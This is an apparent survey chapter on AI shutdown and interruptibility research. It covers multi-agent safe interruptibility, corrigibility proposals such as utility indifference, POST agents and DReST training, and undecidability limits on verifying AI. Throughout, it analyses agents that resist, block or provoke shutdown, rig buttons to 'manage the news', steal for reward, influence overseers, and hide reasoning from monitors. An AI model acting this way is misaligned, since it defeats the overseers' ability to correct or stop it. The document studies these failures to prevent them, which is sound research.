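El Mhamdi and colleagues call a learning rule neutral if its formula doesn't contain θ and the data it uses don't depend on θ once the state, the joint action and the tables are known. Q-learning is neutral because it uses only the state, action, reward and next state, and the environment determines the last two. Ordinary Sarsa isn't neutral, because its data include the next action, which may come from an interruption. Safe Sarsa draws that action from the base policy, so it is neutral.

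Whether a neutral rule is enough depends on whether the agents are joint action learners or independent learners, a distinction made in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). A joint action learner sees what every agent does and keeps a separate estimate for each joint action, while an independent learner keeps estimates only for its own actions.

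For joint action learners, a neutral rule and enough exploration guarantee dynamic safe interruptibility (Theorem 2). An interruption can affect the reward and the next state only by changing the joint action, which these agents record. Bob's car would have one entry for "Adam's car brakes and mine holds its speed" and another for "both hold their speed". Adam's braking changes how often Bob's car updates each entry, but not the value it learns for that entry.

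The tables grow exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each have 4¹⁰ joint actions, so each agent needs about a million entries per state, while an independent learner needs four.

An agent also can't choose its action from a clean table alone, because it controls only its own part of the joint action. Claus and Boutilier's penalty game is an example. Two agents, A and B, choose at the same time and both receive the payoff in the table. The penalty can vary, and here it is −100.

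| | B takes 0 | B takes 1 | B takes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes 0 | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| A takes 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A takes 2 | −100 | 0 | 10 |

Even if A knows all nine payoffs, its best action depends on what B will do. Claus and Boutilier's joint action learners predict this by counting how often the other agent has taken each action. If an operator keeps forcing B to take action 2, A's counts will change and A will adapt to the interruptions, even though they have not affected its table. El Mhamdi and colleagues recognize this gap and say the definition should cover everything a policy depends on.

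As an alternative, El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest minimax, which chooses the action with the best worst case and so needs no prediction. In this game, action 1 never scores below 0, while the other two can lose 100 points. Both agents would therefore choose action 1 and score 2 points each time, when they could score 10.

### Agents that see only their own actions

An independent learner can't tell whether its reward changed because the other agent did something different or because the environment is random. Suppose A and B are independent Q-learners that have settled on action 0 in the penalty game and earn 10 points each time. An operator now forces B to take action 2 on one step in ten. Leaving random exploration aside, A's average reward for action 0 drops to

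0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 100 = −1

Action 1 would give A an average of 0, so A switches to it, even though A itself is never interrupted. B then does best with action 1 too, and the pair earns 2. If the operator stops interrupting B, both agents can keep choosing action 1 indefinitely, because neither gains by changing its action alone.

Independent learners can fall into such traps even without interruptions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a similar game in which two independent Q-learners settle on a payoff of 4 when 10 is available, because each learns while the other is still exploring. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses the penalty game as a test for the same reason.

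El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a neutral rule is not enough for independent learners (Theorem 3). They describe their counterexample as based on the penalty game, but it is actually a simpler game with two actions. Both agents get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. Operators press both buttons at every step, which forces A to take action 0 and B to take action 1, each with probability θ. Suppose B currently prefers action 1 and explores at rate ε. When A takes action 0, it earns 1 only if B also takes 0, which has probability

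(ε/2) · (1 − θ)

With ε = 0.1, that is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% when θ = 0.9. A's updates therefore depend on θ, although θ does not appear in its learning rule.

The agents may also end up uncoordinated. If θ stays at 0.9, A takes action 0 and B takes action 1 at least 90% of the time. Each learns to match the other, so A comes to prefer 1 and B comes to prefer 0. When the operators release the buttons, A chooses 1, B chooses 0, and they earn nothing until they relearn. Claus and Boutilier ran a game of this form without interruptions, and their independent learners soon coordinated, settling on each of the two matching pairs in about half the trials.

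### Leaving out interrupted steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by giving every agent a signal at the end of each step that shows whether any agent was interrupted. If so, all the agents discard that step before they update their tables. In the two-action game, B then takes action 0 on 5% of the remaining steps whatever θ is, as it would without interruptions. With this signal, a neutral rule and enough exploration, independent learners also have dynamic safe interruptibility (Theorem 4).

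This seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong's warning that removing interrupted histories can introduce bias. The bias in *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* arose because the operators deleted exactly the episodes in which an action turned out badly.

In El Mhamdi and colleagues' scheme, a random draw before each action determines whether an agent obeys the button. The probability can depend on the current state, but not on how the action turns out. If the agent obeys 90% of the time, discarding the steps where it obeys removes 90% of both the good and the bad outcomes, so the average stays the same. The agents discard single steps rather than whole episodes, so if an operator interrupts an agent after it has reached a bad state, the step that led there stays in the data.

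The proof therefore requires that interruptions give no information about the outcome beyond what the state and the joint action give. This condition fails if an operator can see something the agents can't. Suppose one bend in five is icy, the cars' sensors can't detect ice, and Adam brakes on every icy bend. With θ = 0.9, only about 2.4% of the bends left in the data are icy, so the cars learn that taking bends fast is almost always safe. El Mhamdi and colleagues rule this out by assuming the agents observe the full state. But they also say that people need interruptions for situations the model doesn't include, and in those situations this assumption is least likely to hold.

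The signal also has to reach every agent. The reviewer who asked about the two definitions pointed out that cars from different manufacturers might not exchange information. El Mhamdi and colleagues concluded that safe interruptibility may be impossible for agents that don't communicate, and that cars would need common communication rules. Their counterexample doesn't prove that it is impossible, because it shows only that a neutral rule is not enough.

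Discarding every step on which any agent is interrupted leaves less data to learn from as the number of agents grows. If each agent is independently interrupted on 5% of steps, ten agents can learn from 60% of their steps, but a hundred can learn from only 0.6%.

### How often the buttons must fail

Both positive results need infinite exploration, and El Mhamdi and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives schedules that are supposed to ensure it. In one of them, the exploration rate ε and the share of presses each agent ignores, 1 − θ, both shrink as

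1/n^(1/m)

where n is the number of visits to the current state and m is the number of agents. This exponent is wrong. Suppose the operators press every button on every visit, and consider a joint action that none of the agents prefers and no interruption forces. The agents take it only if all of them ignore their buttons and explore at the same time, and then happen to pick that combination out of N possible ones. The probability is

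εᵐ · (1 − θ)ᵐ / N

Under the printed schedule, εᵐ and (1 − θ)ᵐ are each proportional to 1/n, so the probability is proportional to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to about 1.64, so the agents eventually stop trying this joint action. In their appendix, El Mhamdi and colleagues write that the product is proportional to 1/n, which would be enough for the agents to keep trying it, but that doesn't follow from the printed schedule.

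The proof works if both rates shrink as

1/n^(1/(2m))

The probability is then proportional to 1/n, so its sum grows without limit. With one agent, this is the square-root schedule for which Orseau and Armstrong proved their result, whereas the printed version would give 1/n.

The corrected schedule makes the buttons much less reliable. With the constants set to 1, each agent ignores this share of presses:

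| Visits to the state | 1 agent | 2 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 40% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 25% | 50% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 13% | 35% |

The exploration rates are the same, so after a million visits each of ten agents would still act at random half the time when nobody interrupts it.

The theorem's other schedule is the logarithmic one from the single-agent proof, and it needs no correction. At step one million, each agent ignores about 7% of presses, however many agents there are. But exploration is much slower than under the corrected schedule. With five agents, the chance that all of them ignore their buttons and explore together at that step is about one in 250 billion, compared with one in a million under the corrected schedule after a million visits.

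El Mhamdi and colleagues designed the schedules for operators who try to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect faster schedules to work in practice. They didn't test this, and another reviewer asked for experiments.

Their proofs also apply only to agents that store their estimates in a table, where an update changes a single entry. In a neural network, an update for one state shifts the estimates for others. If interruptions keep pushing the agents into the same few states, the network may fit those states and become less accurate on the rest. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest storing past experiences and training more often on those recorded long after the last interruption, but they left this to future work.

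## Agents that can plan around their own shutdown

The results on safe interruptibility concern what agents learn from past interruptions. An agent that plans ahead can predict how an interruption would affect its goals before it happens. Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out in *Interruptibility* that Orseau and Armstrong's work doesn't cover this case. If an agent wants some future outcome and realizes that it must keep running to bring it about, it has a reason to prevent the next interruption, whatever it learned from earlier ones. Yudkowsky added that an advanced agent that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to want to keep that code.

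### What a planner expects the button to do

Orseau and Armstrong offer a partial answer with a universal agent that plans but treats interruptions as part of itself, so it plans for a world without them. Hudson (2026) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that this requires a world model that leaves out the agent and the signals that stop it. An agent that understands its own hardware could see that a button press will shut it down.

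Planning as if the button did nothing also leads to the "play dead" problem, because people act as if the button works. Suppose a warehouse robot moves five boxes an hour under supervision and could move eight without it. After pressing the button, the supervisor assumes the robot is off and goes home. In the robot's plans, the only effect of the press is that the supervisor leaves. The robot may therefore block a doorway to provoke a press, expecting to stand still for a minute and then work at full speed. The button does work, so the robot shuts down and gains nothing from blocking the doorway. A more capable agent might provoke the press in a more harmful way.

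One approach is to put the trigger inside the agent, as Ebtekar and Cohen do, so that people don't see a button being pressed and react to it. Another is to make the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the button. The agent then has no reason to provoke a shutdown, but it also won't prepare for one. For example, a robot that plans this way may start unloading a lorry just before its nightly shutdown.

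### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong introduced the term "corrigibility". Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases their criteria as follows:

- The agent shuts down when asked.
- It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
- It doesn't press the button itself or cause others to press it.
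- Any agents it builds also respect shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues also wanted such agents to be honest with their programmers and to repair broken safety mechanisms.

Armstrong's earlier proposal, utility indifference, addresses the second and third criteria by making up for the utility the agent loses in a shutdown. Suppose a robot's remaining work is worth 10 points to it, shutting down is worth 2, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. The robot can block the button or press it itself, losing 0.1 points either way. The table shows the average value of each choice.

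| Compensation for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Block it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| 7.5 | 9.75 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 8 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 8.5 | 10.25 | 9.9 | 10.4 |

The robot leaves the button alone if the compensation is exactly 8 points. At 7.5 points it blocks the button, and at 8.5 points it presses the button itself.

Even exact compensation has drawbacks. The robot is indifferent to whether the button works, so it won't give up 0.1 points to repair it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues also note in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) that such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible.

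The compensation can also give an agent a reason to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss will determine whether the robot's work is worth 10 points or nothing, and the compensation equals the average value of the work when nobody presses the button. If the robot leaves the button alone, it can expect 5 points. If it rigs the button to go off whenever the coin lands tails, the work goes ahead only on heads, when it is worth 10 points. The compensation therefore rises to 10, and the robot gets 10 points whichever way the coin lands.

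### Why an ordinary goal is rarely neutral

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that explain why such incentives are hard to avoid. Under assumptions that include a complete ranking of outcomes, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one. Any agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to cause or prevent a press. For example, if the agent would lose 100 points from a press ten steps from now, preventing it is worth 0.1 points today at γ = 0.5, 35 points at γ = 0.9 and 90 points at γ = 0.99.

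Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. Similarly, a shutdown request is evidence that carrying on may end badly, and an agent that cares about human preferences will take that into account. Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of a catastrophe only if we also assume that the agent hardly cares what people want.

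The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes the same idea precise. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 6 points or −4 points to a person, and only the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 1 point on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the person allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 3 points on average. The agent therefore leaves the decision to the person. This result requires an agent that is already trying to maximize what the person values and a person who chooses well. It can also fail when each of them sees only part of the situation.

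In 2023, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt listed three conditions that guarantee people don't lose out on average: the agent obeys shutdown requests, it keeps the person informed enough to make them when needed, and shutting down does no harm. The guarantee holds only if the person requests shutdown when they should. A backup has to work even when the agent has learned the wrong goal, so it can't depend on the agent caring about what people want.

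### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi first proves that no single reward function can meet all five criteria across a whole class of tasks. In these tasks, the agent maximizes a single stream of rewards and can shut itself down, after which it earns nothing. It can also tamper with its reward, which sets every later reward to more than twice the normal maximum, and some catastrophes earn a positive reward. With a normal maximum of 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, honest work is worth at most 10 points, while tampering brings more than 18. Much of the difficulty comes from assuming that shutdown earns nothing and that some catastrophes are rewarded.

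Nayebi instead scores five objectives separately and gives them very different weights. The single-round theorem uses a version of the off-switch game in which the agent can also send messages. The agent can act at once, wait for a person to allow or stop the action, or shut itself down. The example weights below satisfy the theorem's conditions if the mildest violation of the fourth objective scores −0.5.

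| Objective | Score in one round | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or shutting down without waiting | 400 |
| Keeping the off switch usable | 0 if nothing changes, otherwise negative | 300 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 200 |
| Low impact | 0 if no options are lost, down to −1 | 100 |
| Task | From −10 to 10 | 1 |

An agent that acts without waiting loses 800 points for deference. Even if this gained it the maximum for truthfulness (400), low impact (100) and the task (20), it would still be 280 points short. The best policy is therefore always to wait, leave the switch usable, tell the truth and avoid irreversible changes, and only then to consider the task. A person has to approve every action and so becomes the bottleneck.

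A real agent would have to learn these scores, so Nayebi also bounds the effect of errors. For the weights above, the probability of a violation in one round is at most

0.04 · (planning error + 4 · scoring error)

The planning error is how many points the agent's plan falls short of the best plan, and the scoring error is the largest error in its learned total score across all possible situations. If both are 0.1, the bound is about 2%. But the large weights magnify small mistakes. If each of the five learned scores can be off by 0.001, the total can be off by about 1 point, and the bound rises to 16% even with perfect planning. Tests on a sample of situations can't establish the scoring error, because it covers every situation. Another theorem bounds the probability of violations over many rounds, including for agents that create other agents.

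Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker has modified. No program can decide in every case whether such an agent will ever violate these properties. But over a fixed number of steps, an efficient randomized program can certify an agent's safety. The developer can then use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove the result to an outsider without revealing private details.

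### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Nayebi's agent puts obedience before usefulness, but Hudson's corrigibility transformation is meant to leave the agent just as useful. It converts almost any goal into a version that accepts "updates", which include shutdown, retraining and any other change to the goal made through an approved channel.

The designers first give the agent a way to refuse updates at no cost. This sounds dangerous, but it means that the agent no longer gains anything by disabling a button or hiding its behaviour, because refusing is cheaper. The designers then replace the agent's reward. For each action, the agent receives the total future reward it would expect under the original goal if it refused updates, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts them:

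new reward = Q(state, action with refusal) + δ · [1 if the agent accepts, 0 if it refuses]

The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses an action, and the new discount factor is zero, so later events can't affect its total reward. Its choices still take long-term consequences into account, because Q already includes them.

Suppose the robot in Leike and colleagues' warehouse could refuse interruptions. Treating each route as a single choice, and with δ = 1, the values are as follows:

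| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse interruptions | 42 | 42 |
| Direct route, accept interruptions | −29 | 43 |
| Disable the interruption first, refuse | 38 | 38 |
| Disable the interruption first, accept | 38 | 39 |

The robot takes the direct route under both goals, but it refuses interruption under the original goal and accepts it under the transformed one. The transformed goal gives it a bonus for being willing to accept an interruption, whether or not one happens, whereas a reward for being shut down might have led it to seek interruptions.

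Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that the agent performs as well as under the original goal until the first update request. The proof assumes that the original goal does not include preserving itself for its own sake, and that the world responds to the agent's actions regardless of the goal behind them. Designers also have to ensure that every way of disrupting updates carries at least a small penalty, since the agent has no reason to avoid a disruption without one. A modified version covers any new agents that the agent creates.

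The agent needs good estimates of what would happen if it refused a request, and the "play dead" problem can return through these estimates. If the supervisor would go home after making a request even when the agent refused it, provoking a request may serve the original goal. The transformed agent would then also provoke the request, even though it would accept it rather than refuse. Designers could reduce this risk by making refusals obvious to everyone.

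In Hudson's gridworlds, standard training produced agents that resisted updates, and the transformation corrected this. Hudson also tested the idea on language models, applying it only through the prompt. The models then disguised their reasoning much less often from a monitor that could shut them down.

### No preference about when to stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, starts from an assumption in the shutdown theorems, that the agent can rank all outcomes. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from its start to its shutdown. Thornley proposes to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST):

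- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" refers only to behaviour here. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

No single scale of values can represent such an agent's preferences. Suppose it chooses at random between a short life in which it makes one paperclip and a long life in which it makes two. If the long life improves to three paperclips, the agent still chooses at random, although it always chooses three paperclips over two when the lives are equally long. Similarly, a person may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Utility indifference requires an exact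 balance, so a change of half a point can create a preference, but this agent still has no preference between the short and long lives however the paperclip counts change.

An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would be useless as a safety measure. Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world won't do this, because it never chooses between options that guarantee when shutdown will happen. Every action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, and the agent can only make one of them more likely.

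The argument then relies on the principle that an agent won't give anything up to change the odds among outcomes it has no preference between. For example, if a wheel will decide which free ice cream a customer gets, and the customer has no preference among the flavours, they won't pay a dollar to make one flavour more likely. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely, a property Thornley calls Neutrality. More exactly, if two options give a positive probability to the same lengths, and one option is at least as good for every length and better for some length, the agent always chooses that option.

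In Thornley's main example, the agent cares only about paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs one paperclip.

| | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Probability of late shutdown | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown because resisting has a value of 1.8 and allowing it has a value of 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown is better at both lengths, so the agent allows it, even though its goal has nothing to do with what people want.

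The result applies whenever resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at some trajectory length and better off at none. Thornley expects this to be true almost always, because resisting takes time and energy that the agent could have used to pursue its goal. An exception would be an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. Installing several separate buttons would reduce that risk.

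Resisting successfully could also be evidence that the agent is powerful. If the agent expects to make ten paperclips after a successful attempt, resisting looks better in the case where it lives longer, and Neutrality no longer determines whether it resists. Thornley replies that succeeding with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore make only a token attempt, which would barely change its chances of avoiding shutdown.

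Thornley also considers agents that build other agents. Soares and colleagues wanted the agents built this way to remain correctable. The easiest way for a neutral agent to get help is to copy itself, and its copies will be neutral too.

### The price of ignoring the odds

Neutrality alone doesn't tell an agent how to trade a loss at one length against a gain at another. Suppose it can earn a dollar now or invest and earn three dollars later, if it is still running. With a few more assumptions about consistent choice, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. The agent chooses X over Y if

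Σ u(X | length l) > Σ u(Y | length l)

where u is the expected utility if the agent's life has length l, and the sum is over all the possible lengths. Earning the dollar gives 1 + 1 = 2 and investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. An ordinary maximizer would multiply each term by the probability of that length. A Neutrality+ agent leaves the probabilities out, and so acts like someone who is certain that nothing they do can change when they will die.

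An agent with no preference about how long it operates might be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that makes money for its user can work or steal. Work earns $1 now and leaves a 99% chance of staying in operation and earning another $100. Theft earns $2 now but leaves only a 1% chance of earning the other $100. Theft earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the agent steals. The user can then expect about $3, compared with $100 from honest work. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft, since it won't resist. That is a reasonable answer if the first mistakes are small, but a single reckless act can do permanent harm.

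A neutral agent might also "manage the news" by building a helper that prevents its shutdown only when its prospects turn out to be good, because this raises the average value of its longer lives. Thornley expects such schemes to be rare because they use up resources, and expects an agent that attempts one to choose the version that uses the fewest, which will often be easy to notice.

### Training an agent not to care

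Thornley and colleagues designed a reward function for training such agents, the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). An agent plays the same small gridworld many times without remembering earlier rounds. It collects coins and can press a button that delays the end of the round. In round i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

where n is the number of times the agent has already chosen a life of this length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the highest coin total available for this length, and λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the longer one in all four rounds so far. In round 5, it can earn at most 0.81 by choosing the longer life again, but up to 1.23 by choosing the shorter one. It would do best to alternate, but it can't remember what it chose last time, so its best policy is to choose at random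 and then collect as much as it can in the time available. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward does both perfectly.

"Usefulness" is the share of the available coins that the agent collects for the length it has chosen, and "neutrality" is the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 for an even split, about 0.75 for a split of 79 to 21, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. In nine gridworlds, simple agents that stored their policies in tables learned to be both useful and neutral, and needed only slightly more training than ordinary agents to collect coins well.

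In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to neural networks and to gridworlds the agents hadn't seen. They trained agents with A2C and PPO, both of which adjust a policy directly, for 100 million steps on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice descriptions of similar tasks. The table shows averages over five runs.

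| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.966 |

Gridworld agents trained with DReST scored higher on usefulness than those trained with the ordinary reward, by 11% for PPO and 17% for A2C. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the DReST agents from overfitting to their training gridworlds, since the ordinary agents did better in training. The language model took considerably longer to reach full usefulness with DReST.

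However, the usefulness score doesn't penalize an agent for choosing a short life with few coins. In one of Cullen and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short life or a coin worth 4 in a long one. An ordinary agent always takes the 4 and a perfectly neutral agent averages 3, but both have a usefulness of 1. If the second coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would earn 100 and the neutral one would average 51.

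Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax" and compares the agent to a tax dodger. The dodger doesn't pay because they would rather not have paid whether or not they end up in jail, and they ignore that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley answers this kind of objection by saying that the agent isn't making a mistake, because it doesn't prefer longer lives. But its user may well prefer them, and the user bears the loss.

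Cullen and colleagues also tested the language model on 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer offered more reward on average but reduced human oversight, while the alternative offered more reward for any given lifespan. The model with ordinary training chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, compared with 47% for the model with DReST training. A fully neutral agent would never have done so. Because 47% is close to a coin flip, the DReST model may have learned to choose at random without learning not to give up reward to change its lifespan.

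### Very unlikely futures

One commenter on *The shutdown problem: incomplete preferences as a solution*, Thornley's 2024 forum post on an earlier version of the idea, tentatively guessed that any absolute constraint of this kind would cripple an agent. Hudson objects more specifically that a POST agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed, which can reduce its performance and isn't enough to make it corrigible.

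Suppose people have ordered an agent to shut down tonight, and it has a one-in-a-million chance of still running tomorrow. It can finish a report today, worth 1 point, or prepare for a project worth 10 points tomorrow. Under Neutrality+, the report scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the project scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent spends its last day on a project it will almost certainly never carry out. The "play dead" problem can also return, because people will probably believe the agent is off if the command fails, and it may plan for a future without supervision.

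Thornley's proposal softens this objection by letting designers give each length its own weight. If tomorrow's weight is one in a million, the project scores only 0.00001. But designers fix the weights in training, and the agent doesn't change them when an order arrives, so the same weight would make it neglect tomorrow on an ordinary day, when it will almost certainly still be running.

Designers can also define shutdown as the moment when the agent receives the signal. No trajectory then continues past the signal, so the agent gains nothing by surviving it. Designers would still need a reliable way to stop the agent at that moment, and the problem remains between a person's decision to shut the agent down and the arrival of the signal. In Cullen and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent's moves fully determined how long it ran, so the scores don't show how a trained agent would treat a one-in-a-million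 chance.

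## What cannot be proved about a general-purpose learner

Nayebi's finding that no program can always tell whether a tampered-with agent will misbehave is an instance of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem rules out much less than some writers think when they take it to mean that nobody can ever prove a general-purpose AI safe.

### One checker for every program

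Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does, rather than of its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem applies to "never deletes a file that has no backup", which describes behaviour, but not to "contains a loop", which describes code.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Now suppose somebody had a perfect checker for the rule about files, and wanted to know whether program a stops on input i. They could write a new program, t, with two steps:

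1. Simulate a on input i, without touching any files.
2. Delete the only copy of a file.

Suppose a perfect checker could decide whether any program is safe. For any program a that does nothing unsafe itself, let t be the program that runs a and then deletes a file it must not delete. If a runs forever, t never deletes the file, so it is safe. If a stops, t deletes the file, so it is unsafe. Checking t would therefore determine whether a stops. No program can determine this for every such a (the halting problem), so the perfect checker can't exist.

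The theorem rules out a procedure that accepts every program, always answers and is always right. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can be right whenever it does answer. Gordon's model checker always answers, but it accepts only finite plans, and Nayebi's certificate covers only a fixed number of steps. People can also prove that a particular program is safe. For example, if a is just the instruction "repeat forever", one line of reasoning shows that t is safe.

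A related limit does apply to single programs. In any fixed system of axioms that proves only true statements, some safe programs have no proof of safety. Otherwise a computer could decide whether any given program is safe by running it while searching for a proof of its safety. Either the run would reveal unsafe behavior or the search would find a proof. But designers choose what they build, so they can avoid programs they can't prove safe.

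*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws a more pessimistic conclusion about systems that modify themselves. It accepts that an algorithm can check a general system at one moment, but argues that no algorithm can extend that check to the system's later changes to itself. On this view, a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because an adequate supervisor would be just as general and would need its own supervisor.

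Undecidability is a problem for a system that may rewrite any part of itself in any way. But Gordon's agents keep their safety certificate through every change if they only delete behaviour, and REVEL's neural network can keep learning indefinitely behind a shield that isn't itself a general intelligence. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* concludes, with arguments from several fields, that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Undecidability alone doesn't support this conclusion, since developers can refuse to run any system they can't verify, though they may lose some useful systems that way.

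### Programs that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, take Rice's theorem as a reason to change how developers build AI. They propose starting with a few components and operations that engineers have proved safe, and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. This method yields infinitely many provably safe systems, although it leaves out many others. They also want every system to stop after a finite number of steps.

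An ordinary neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed size. In principle, a program could test it on every input, but even 1,000 bits of input allow about 10³⁰¹ possibilities, which is too many to test. Melo and colleagues instead suggest a filter, in which a "judge" program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a fixed, approved answer. The filter works with any model that always stops, but someone still has to write a judge that recognizes harm.

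An AI agent runs such a model in a loop, which may never end. Melo and colleagues would add a step counter that forces a stop, or give the agent a goal in which time becomes more and more expensive:

U = R − α · e^(βt)

Here R is the reward for the task, t is the running time, and α and β set the cost. If R is at most 100, α is 1 and β is 0.1 per minute, the cost exceeds any possible reward after about 46 minutes. The counter is the better option because Melo and colleagues are mainly concerned with models that don't pursue the goal their designers specified, and such a model might also ignore the cost of time.

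Safety can be undecidable even for programs that always halt, so the claim that halting makes other properties decidable is too strong. For any program A and input i, consider a second program that receives a number n, simulates A on i for n steps, and deletes a file it must not delete if A has stopped by then. The second program always halts, but it is safe for every n exactly when A never stops on i. A perfect safety checker for programs that always halt would therefore solve the halting problem. A single time limit for all inputs restores decidability, because a program can read only so much of its input within the limit, which leaves finitely many cases to test.

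Even then, halting doesn't make a system safe, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A program that deletes the file and stops a millisecond later meets any time limit. An agent could also start another program just before it stops, so the limit has to cover everything the agent starts. A time limit does help against harm that builds up slowly, as in Melo and colleagues' example of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods.

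### A question the system can't answer

A theorem about AI systems that answer questions seems to put safety and general intelligence in direct conflict. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use these definitions:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
- People trust a system if they assume that it is safe.
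- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

One paper proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI. One task it considers is determining whether a given program always stops. Let A be an AI system that does this, and assume for simplicity that A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Let G be a program that runs A to check whether G itself always stops. If A answers yes, G loops forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once.

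If A answered "yes", the answer would be false, so a safe A never answers "yes", and G therefore stops. Anyone who trusts A can prove this, but A can't say that G stops without making it false. A fails on a problem that people can solve, so it isn't an AGI.

In the full proof, G inspects a record of A's computation instead of running A, which extends the result to systems that answer at random or may never finish. Developers could build an improved system that answers correctly for G, but the same construction would produce a new program on which that system fails. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to checking whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, if A always finishes and never enters such a state itself. They also prove a version for systems whose probabilities may be off by up to 25 percentage points.

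The result depends heavily on its definitions. A system that correctly explains how to poison a reservoir counts as "safe" because the explanation is true. The definition of AGI is so strict that one unsolved problem disqualifies a system, even a problem built from the system's own code. A later version of the paper replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which describes the result better.

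The human's advantage over A comes from assuming that A never errs. Another program given the same assumption could also solve the problem, and if the assumption is wrong, the human's proof fails. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that A may still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general. An engineer using A to vet software would reject G when A declined to answer, and would lose nothing of value.

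### A model, a specification and a verifier

None of these theorems prevents developers from demanding proof before a powerful AI acts. The position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals for doing this. They all have three parts, which an AI that manages a power grid can illustrate:

- The world model describes what the AI's actions would do, such as how switching off one line changes the load on the others.
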